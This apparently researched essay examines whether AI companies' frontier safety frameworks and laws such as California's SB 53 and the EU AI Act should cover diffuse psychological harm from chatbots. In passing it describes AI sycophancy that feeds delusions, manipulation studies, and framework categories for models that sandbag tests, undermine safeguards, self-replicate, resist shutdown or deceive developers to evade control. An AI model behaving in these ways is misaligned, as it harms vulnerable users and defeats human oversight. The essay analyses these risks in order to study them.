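# Should catastrophic-risk frameworks for AI cover psychological injury and other harms spread across many users?

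## What are catastrophic-risk frameworks, and what makes a harm diffuse?

A catastrophic-risk framework is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for finding, measuring and limiting the most serious dangers of its own models. Companies also call it a "frontier safety framework", where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Most of these frameworks cover three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. Unlike an ordinary safety policy, most also commit the company to withholding a model if tests find a dangerous ability and the company has no adequate protection against it.

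The same companies run chatbots for the general public. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. Plaintiffs and some clinicians now link suicides, delusions and damaging attachments to long conversations with these chatbots. People disagree about whether rules designed around weapons should also apply to these injuries, and they can easily misunderstand each other because "catastrophic", "psychological harm" and "cover" each have more than one meaning.

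### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it argued that a company should use scientific evidence to decide in advance when it is safe to keep building and releasing a model.

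In May 2024, the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies had agreed, as part of a summit in Seoul, to publish frameworks of this kind. Each company would say at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable, and in the extreme case would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments where they think it appropriate. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies as of December 2025 and found conditions for halting a release in nine of them.

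The frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its ninth version, as voluntary, although California and the European Union have since begun to regulate some of what the frameworks cover.

### From threat model to release decision

The machinery is easiest to follow in one company's rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and with one danger, a biological weapon.

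OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to disaster, including who would cause it, what skills they would have, and where the AI would help. One of its biology threat models concerns a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expertise. Analysts can start with a disaster and work back to the AI's part in it, or start with an AI ability and work forward to a disaster it could lead to. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, favours combining the two approaches.

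OpenAI then runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can supply critical information at five stages of making a weapon, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions are about troubleshooting the laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an ill-intentioned person could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a way to get more.

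The company then compares the results with a threshold. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. The risk a model adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible is its marginal risk, and a model that only repeats what a search engine offers adds little. The company rates a model "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could run the whole engineering process itself once connected to the right equipment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses both scores and judgement to decide whether the model has reached either level.

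OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and during development as well if the model is rated Critical. Safeguards against someone trying to make a weapon can include training the model to refuse even when users try to trick it, monitoring for misuse, and limiting access to people the company trusts. OpenAI is supposed to measure how well each safeguard works.

The last step is the release decision. The committee can recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The company therefore evaluates its own work at every step, though it may bring in outside testers when it thinks a release calls for them.

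The Frontier Model Forum describes this pattern as "if-then": if a model reaches a given ability, the company must put specified protections in place. This suits dangers nobody has seen yet, because a company can decide how to respond before a disaster happens. A release gate is a rule that forbids release until the company meets a stated condition.

These rules have recently affected how companies develop and release models. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra over its hacking ability, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that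 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Companies may still work on harms that fall outside their frameworks. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work deals with many harms below its framework's threshold. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it wrote that it also monitored and prepared for risks other than catastrophic ones. The Frontier Model Forum presents the frameworks as an extra layer on top of companies' general risk policies. OpenAI (2026) also published a newer type of document, a Frontier Governance Framework written for regulators to match new legal requirements. It includes harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

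### One event, or many separate injuries

Governments tend to define a catastrophe as an event. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a model, uses the word only for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cause tens of billions of pounds of damage. The US emergency agency FEMA describes a catastrophe as an incident with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. The release of a pathogen fits both definitions. It has a starting point, a cause that investigators can look for, and victims who fall ill with the same disease. OpenAI sets its threshold, which it calls severe harm, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That wording does not require the harm to come from a single event, though another of OpenAI's criteria requires it to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

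Diffuse harm reaches people separately, in many unconnected conversations, and is large only in total. Cigarettes and traffic do harm in roughly this way. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot with a billion users caused one death per million users, about 1,000 people would die, which is roughly the British threshold for a catastrophe. Those people need not have lived in the same town, died in the same week or seen the same doctor.

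A harm spread across many users is hard to see. A family knows of one death and a psychiatrist perhaps of a few cases, and each case has other possible causes, such as an earlier illness or a bereavement. People also develop psychosis and take their own lives without any chatbot, at a rate that epidemiologists call the base rate. The cases a chatbot adds are the excess above that rate, and only someone with figures for a large population can look for them. The company that holds the conversation logs is better placed than most to do so.

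A diffuse harm can still be severe for a person it affects, as when someone dies by suicide. Thousands of injuries with no visible connection could also have a single cause, because when a company changes its chatbot, the change can reach all the users within days.

The weapons scenarios also differ from chatbot injuries in who is hurt and whether anyone intended it. In the biological example, a malicious person gets help from the model and hurts others. When a chatbot conversation causes psychological injury, the injured person is usually the user, and often nobody meant any harm; any fault lies in how the model ordinarily behaves. The Frontier Model Forum observes that AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than aviation safety does, where engineers mostly guard against unintended failure. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusion seems closer to an unintended failure. This is one reason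 why adding mental health to the existing list of risks would not be enough without changing other parts of the frameworks.

### Four kinds of psychological injury

Psychological injury here means lasting harm to a person's mental health or grip on reality, including self-harm that follows from it. This definition excludes many short-lived effects. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems who had also had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. About half of the episodes interfered with daily life. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. Because everyone surveyed had already had a bad experience, the results cannot show how common such experiences are. The experiences varied widely, and the researchers identified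 21 types of negative effect. The argument about frameworks mostly concerns four broader groups, which people often merge.

Suicide and self-harm are the most serious of these harms. Deaths are also the easiest of these outcomes to count because they are officially recorded, though a death certificate will not show what part a chatbot played. A chatbot might contribute by describing methods, encouraging someone who has said they want to die, or failing to direct that person to help.

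A delusion is a false belief held against all evidence. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with very little sleep and reckless decisions. The press calls cases linked to heavy chatbot use "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The usual worry is that the chatbot accepts a user's belief in a secret mission or revolutionary theory and helps to elaborate it. A doctor can diagnose such an episode and a patient can recover from it, sometimes after losing a job or a marriage.

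Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships, duties or wellbeing. It is harder to say where this injury begins. Talking to a chatbot every night is not enough to qualify, and it may comfort a lonely person. The displacement causes the damage, and an outsider reading the conversation may be unable to see it.

Another harm is the slow loss of judgement or relationships. Over months, a person may hand more and more decisions to a chatbot, stop checking its answers, or come to find friends tiresome compared with something so accommodating. No single conversation does the harm, and nobody calls a doctor. The harm is diffuse because it is spread across each person's life as well as across the population. It could turn out to be the most widespread of the four, but it is also the hardest to establish, because researchers would have to follow people for a long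 time and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less.

One person can suffer several of these harms together, but they are worth separating because it is easy to use evidence about one to support a claim about another. Researchers can learn little about how many people grow dependent from a lawsuit over a death, or about suicide from a survey of lonely heavy users.

Discussion of all four often returns to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the training can reward agreement as well as accuracy. In a trivial case, the model abandons a correct sum because the user objects to it. The same tendency is dangerous when the user believes that strangers are following him, or has decided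 to stop taking his medication. Sycophancy is a behaviour of the model, which may or may not injure the user. Chandra and colleagues list 19 AI behaviours separately from the 21 effects, and add 15 circumstances, such as the user's state of mind, that can influence whether a behaviour leads to an effect. A test can therefore find frequent sycophancy in a model without showing that the model has hurt anyone. A model that never flatters can also still handle a crisis badly.

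### What "cover" can mean

Someone who wants the frameworks to "cover" psychological injury may be asking for any of four things. The least demanding is research, in which the company studies the harm and works on ways to measure it without committing to any particular response. OpenAI's framework formally provides for this in its Research Categories, which include nuclear weapons and models that underperform in safety tests. Mental health is not one of these categories, but OpenAI studies it anyway. MentalHealthBench, published in September 2026, is a set of tests built around realistic mental health conversations, and more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop it.

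Measuring the harm at each release requires more of a company. OpenAI uses the term Tracked Category for a capability that it measures at every release the framework covers. A company could do the same for sycophancy or emotional reliance, running the same tests on each new model to see whether it was worse than the last. It could go further and make release depend on the results, in which case it would hold back a model that failed until it had fixed the model or added protections. Public reporting means publishing the test results, whether or not they affected the release.

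A company can measure a harm and report the results without making a model's release depend on them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and claimed that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. OpenAI released the update to users on 3 October 2025 and published the addendum on 27 October.

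People can support research into these harms, publication of test results, or the use of those results to decide whether a model is released, without supporting all three. A psychiatrist who thinks the present tests are crude might want every result published but object to letting the tests decide a release, since they would block some good models and pass some bad ones. A regulator might care a great deal about using tests to decide releases and much less about publication. A company might willingly pay for the research but resist any duty to publish the results, because lawyers suing it would read them too.

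## Which harms do the companies' frameworks cover, and why was persuasion dropped?

From December 2023 until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it, persuasion was the one danger in the company's framework that works through conversation. The framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion category was mostly about elections and fraud rather than protecting vulnerable users, but its wording came closer to psychological injury than anything in the later framework.

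### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined persuasion as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, with model-generated material, whether a fixed text or a live conversation. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a campaigner talking to one voter at a time. OpenAI worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost, so it graded models by the human work they could match.

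| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap help for biased journalism, election campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
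| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI scored each model before and after adding protections. It could release a model only if the score after protections was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below. The same limits applied to persuasion and biological weapons.

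Read on its own, the Critical definition might cover a chatbot that talks users into suicide, but only if it could convince "almost anyone". A chatbot that was dangerous only to the small number of people prone to mania would not qualify. OpenAI had in mind someone using the model on other people. Its reasons for the thresholds concern voters, states and scam victims, and it put its tests for social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) in the same category.

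OpenAI's first framework was looser than its successor in ways that might have made it easier to argue for including mental health. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". It did not specify how many individuals or require the harm to be sudden. It also wrote that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for risks it had missed, but it did not add a category for mental health.

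### How OpenAI rated GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is now central to the lawsuits over psychological injury. Before any of those cases existed, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk and published the result in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on how it tested the model. The text version was rated just inside Medium and the voice version Low. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model, which was still low enough to release.

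For the text rating, OpenAI tested articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers and measured how much each changed people's opinions on political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

OpenAI's voice study measured changes in the stated party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Recorded clips of the AI voice shifted opinion 78% as much as clips of a human voice, and conversations with the AI shifted it 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI then played the participants recordings arguing the other side, to undo any influence on them.

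These were serious experiments on whether GPT-4o could swing an election, but they have little bearing on what the model might do to a lonely or delusional user over several months. The topics were political, the longest follow-up was a week, and participants were not chosen for being vulnerable.

OpenAI did discuss attachment in the same system card, but in a chapter on social impacts, outside the tests that produced the rating. During early testing, it had noticed people saying things that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These remarks seemed benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that friendship with a chatbot might comfort lonely people but also reduce their need for human company. It also said that a model that remembered personal details and completed tasks could make people dependent on it.

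By August 2024, OpenAI had described emotional reliance in print and said it intended to study it further. But it had set no threshold for emotional reliance, and no finding about it could have changed GPT-4o's rating. OpenAI had not designed the framework to detect the model's effects on users.

### The five criteria

The second version of the framework appeared on 15 April 2025. The first had listed its risks without a formal test for choosing them. OpenAI now set five criteria, and a capability has to create a risk that meets all of them before it becomes a Tracked Category:

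1. Plausible: OpenAI can trace a "causal pathway" from the capability to a severe harm, with frontier AI making it possible.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests, and the abilities they measure "closely track" how likely the model is to make that harm possible.
3. Severe: at least one believable threat model for the capability ends in severe harm, in OpenAI's sense of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
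4. Net new: the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI. "As described" includes the scale, the cost and who is responsible, and OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, its severe harms "are immediately felt", or are inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy them.

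OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published shortly before. Meta's framework had four criteria in almost the same words, and OpenAI added the requirement that a risk be measurable. This requirement is practical, since a company cannot make release depend on a test that does not exist. But it also means that a danger can stay off the list because nobody has yet found a good way to measure it.

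OpenAI created the Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The company commits to working out how the harm might happen, improving the tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where it can. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework. The five categories are acting independently over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

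OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach one of the capability thresholds, including every frontier model and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Because the thresholds concern what a model can do, an update that made a chatbot more flattering but no better at biology, hacking or AI research would probably not need testing under the framework, however many people used it.

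### OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion

OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph of the new framework, writing that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It wrote that it already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, had built safeguards to support that ban, and would continue to investigate misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to shift public opinion). It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops labels showing where a piece of media came from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

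OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Perhaps it thought persuasion could not kill or gravely injure thousands of people. Changes of opinion are also slow and often reversible, so they may not meet the fifth criterion. It is less obvious that persuasion failed on measurability, because OpenAI had been measuring it for over a year against thresholds set in advance. OpenAI could still fairly argue that a shift in party preference, as measured in its tests, does not "closely track" any severe harm.

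OpenAI also removed nuclear weapons from its Tracked Categories, and it explained that decision in much more detail than the one on persuasion. It said that the important information is classified, that materials are hard to obtain, and that it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It moved nuclear risks to the Research Categories, which exist for capabilities that fail the criteria, but did not move persuasion there. The framework therefore does not commit OpenAI to developing better tests for persuasion or reviewing whether to track it again.

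The framework comes closest to addressing mental health in the same paragraph. In a parenthetical remark, OpenAI said that it continued to study "the persuasive and relational capabilities of models", including their effects on emotional wellbeing, and linked to research on how people use ChatGPT emotionally. It set no threshold or deadline for this work and treated wellbeing as a matter to handle outside the framework.

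In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how it wants its models to behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The last two target people who use a model to influence others, and would not help a user harmed by their own conversations with a model. The Model Spec might help such a user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the latest revision in November and devoted a section to sycophancy. But Mowshowitz also describes the document as an account of what OpenAI aspires for its models to do, which is much weaker than a condition that a model must meet before release.

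### What critics said at the time

The removal drew immediate criticism, mostly about politics. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for *Fortune* the day after publication. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that provides tools against AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake to downgrade deception as language models grew more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

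Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, came closest to the present argument. Radsch objected that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children", and to people who know little about AI or live under authoritarian governments. A test that averages over thousands of participants can miss harm to particular groups like these. Radsch's article gives no figures and no examples of anyone a chatbot had hurt.

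An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the change. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion, and added that persuasion is difficult to test for before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent category than weapons or hacking. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT that gives this view some support, in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A company that held back every persuasive model would also hold back models that are good at talking people out of false beliefs.

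Other critiques of the new framework raised different concerns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on an AI safety forum, expressed moderate concern about the capability thresholds, especially those for hacking. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, a September 2025 paper, compared OpenAI's choices with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. It concluded that OpenAI had given low priority to evaluating 21 of the catalogue's 24 categories. That count does not by itself show a flaw, because a framework for the gravest dangers should leave out most of a general catalogue.

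By the paper's reading, OpenAI's framework requests some evaluations but strictly requires none, and the chief executive can decide who carries them out, what resources they get, and whether they happen at all. If that is right, adding psychological injury to the framework would not guarantee that anyone tested for it.

### Google's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The laboratory told Axios that it had developed new tests for this purpose (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

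Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, is the latest that Google DeepMind lists. Under this version, a model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people in situations identified as high-stakes, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

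Parts of this definition seem to fit a harmful chatbot conversation. King (2026) writes for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the threshold concerns "direct human-AI interactions", so a model could reach it by talking to people one at a time, without spreading mass propaganda. Google also refers to expected harm and does not mention a single event, which might allow many separate injuries to be counted together.

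Google's framework still does not cover injury to a single user, because one death, however terrible, is not harm at severe scale. Google also classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions because its training rewarded agreement, there is no threat actor. The framework has a separate section on models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, but it deals with models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research.

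Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, that might have suited manipulation better. These levels (unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories) are for harm that is "significant" but not severe. So far Google has set them for weapons and for models that might escape oversight, but not for manipulation, and has said that it may add others. A model that manipulated people well enough to do significant but not severe damage would therefore not reach any of the framework's thresholds.

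Google and OpenAI also treat slow harm differently. OpenAI requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Google acknowledges that its manipulation scenarios unfold slowly and that society could defend itself, but it uses these points only to argue against very costly protection of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it, so a slow harm can stay on Google's list. Anyone who thinks that a catastrophe must be sudden has to explain why Google's similar framework does not require suddenness.

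Google DeepMind has also shown that this capability can be tested, at least in part. King describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one set, the model tried to influence people's behavior in simulated investments, and in another it tried to change which dietary supplements they preferred. The researchers compared models told to manipulate people, models not explicitly told to do so, and a condition without AI. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether the tactics worked.

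The models were most manipulative when told to be. They were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. The condition in which the models were not explicitly told to manipulate is the most relevant to psychological injury, because injured users have seldom asked the model to manipulate them. But the study measured choices about money and supplements in a laboratory. Google DeepMind is now considering how it could ethically study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. Such a study would be much more like the cases in the lawsuits, which would also make it much harder to do safely.

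In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but judged that it did not understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Meta's framework of early 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Harmful manipulation returns to OpenAI

OpenAI's document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed on 28 May 2026. It covers four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

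OpenAI describes the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives the examples of influence operations, election interference, and other organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. These examples are all close to the persuasion category OpenAI had removed a year earlier. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking. It applies less easily to a chatbot that feeds a delusion by accident, because "strategic" suggests a plan.

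OpenAI's definition of serious risk is also different. It includes a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The death threshold is far below the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, but lowering it does little to cover diffuse harm, since 60 suicides in 60 towns would not be a single incident. Because the definition "includes" these cases, it does not strictly exclude other kinds of severe harm.

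OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It also estimates how likely and how severe the other three risks are, but says it is still at an early stage of working out how to do this for manipulation. It says its approach "remains exploratory" because manipulation is so new as a systemic risk. That explanation is odd, because OpenAI published four levels of persuasive ability in 2023 and tested a model against them on thousands of people in 2024. It does not mention those levels, even to argue that they were badly designed.

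OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release. This makes sense for influence operations, because investigators can find a covert campaign's accounts, posting patterns and target only once it has begun. But it leaves no working check on manipulation before release. OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it uses its tiers to decide what is acceptable. Since it has no tiers for manipulation, it is hard to see what result could stop a release.

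Monitoring could still detect harm to individual users. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident from user feedback, automated detection, regulators or the press, and will then investigate the cause and scale. A grieving family's complaint could arrive through any of these channels. It is less clear whether the company would treat the complaint as an incident under this document, because the document's description of manipulation focuses on campaigns.

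### OpenAI's framework since then

OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework yet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, citing Astra's hacking ability and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. The announcement does not mention persuasion or mental health.

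In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still applying the April 2025 text on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised around containing models, testing their alignment, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has a team to do this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this. Even if the team remains, a company rewriting its rules in response to a hacking emergency seems unlikely to attend to emotional reliance unless somebody makes it do so.

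### Has the case for dropping persuasion aged?

AI systems have become much more persuasive since OpenAI made its decision. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In OpenAI's 2024 study, a conversation with GPT-4o's voice had moved people only about two-thirds as much as a conversation with another person.

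On OpenAI's 2023 scale, Medium meant being as persuasive as an ordinary opinion piece or a randomly chosen member of the public. Models that persuade better than experts are clearly past that level. It is hard to say whether they have reached High, because OpenAI never explained how it would recognise a "country-wide change agent" in a test. If persuasion were still a Tracked Category under the old rules, the company would have to decide whether each model had reached High before releasing it, and might have to add protections first.

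The new results make it harder to defend the removal on the grounds that AI persuasion is nothing new or is too difficult to measure. A political party could hire skilled canvassers in 2021, but nobody could hire millions of them at almost no cost. Researchers have also now compared AI persuasion with that of experts and, through the donations, measured its effect on real behaviour. The objection about severity still holds. Giving money to charity is not a grave injury, and neither experiment connects persuasive skill with deaths or with damage on the scale OpenAI requires.

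Dropping persuasion matters less to the argument about psychological injury than it might seem, because a persuasion test measures how far a model can move people away from what they already think. In the typical account of AI psychosis, the user supplies the belief and the chatbot goes along with it. This takes very little persuasive skill, so a model that scored Low on OpenAI's old scale could still do it every day. Restoring the 2023 category would improve protection against AI persuasion in election campaigns and scams, and perhaps against a chatbot that talks someone into self-harm. But OpenAI would have to measure sycophancy to catch a chatbot that agrees too readily.

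## Which laws address mass-casualty risk, and which address harm to individual users?

Since 2025, California has passed one law about AI disasters and two about chatbots that people confide in, and the disaster law overlaps little with the other two. It applies to companies that train the largest models and makes their once-voluntary frameworks compulsory. The chatbot laws apply to anyone who offers such a chatbot to the public, and cover suicide, self-harm and the treatment of children. New York divides its laws in much the same way. The European Union's rules are less clearly separated and come closest to covering both mass-casualty risk and harm to individual users.

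### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments.

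A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to meet three conditions:

1. Size: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
2. Single incident: the harm arises "from a single incident".
3. Pathway: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

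OpenAI's compliance document repeats the figures and the single-incident wording. But the law's list of pathways does at least as much as those conditions to exclude psychological injury. Fifty-one suicides would meet the size condition, and a lawyer might argue that they were a single incident if they all followed from one faulty update, because the law does not define "incident". The deaths would still have to occur through one of the listed pathways. The nearest is conduct that would be murder if a human committed it, but California's penal code treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate felony, which SB 53 does not list. Covering these deaths would therefore require changing more than the single-incident rule.

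SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. This is a version of the marginal-risk test, and it would probably exclude the risk from a chatbot repeating a suicide method found on a public website.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include any catastrophe as defined above, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They also include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury.

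A single death can therefore be reportable under SB 53 if it follows from a theft or a loss of control. The law does not define "loss of control", so a bereaved family might argue that the phrase covers a chatbot that encouraged suicide against its developer's instructions. That argument looks weak, because the legislature's findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks.

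Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can also be penalized for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise in it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on critical safety incidents. An employee on another team who found that a new model was worsening users' delusions would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

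### New York and Illinois

New York replaced its original frontier AI law with one modelled on California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same conditions on size, single incidents and pathways, so it also excludes chatbot suicides.

New York and California differ mainly in how they enforce their laws. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but has no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. Individuals cannot sue under the act.

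New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with a new state office by that date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce it. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

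New York's law, unlike California's, provides one possible way to collect information on harm to individual users. The new office can consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and it might use this power to ask for figures on users in crisis. But new requirements must be consistent with the law's purpose, and the legislature's findings are about catastrophic risk, so a company would have good grounds to object. The office can also recommend changes to the law in its annual report, due from 2028.

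### Does Europe require companies to assess psychological injury?

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be specific to those models' high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. That effect can result from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

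The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that breach those duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

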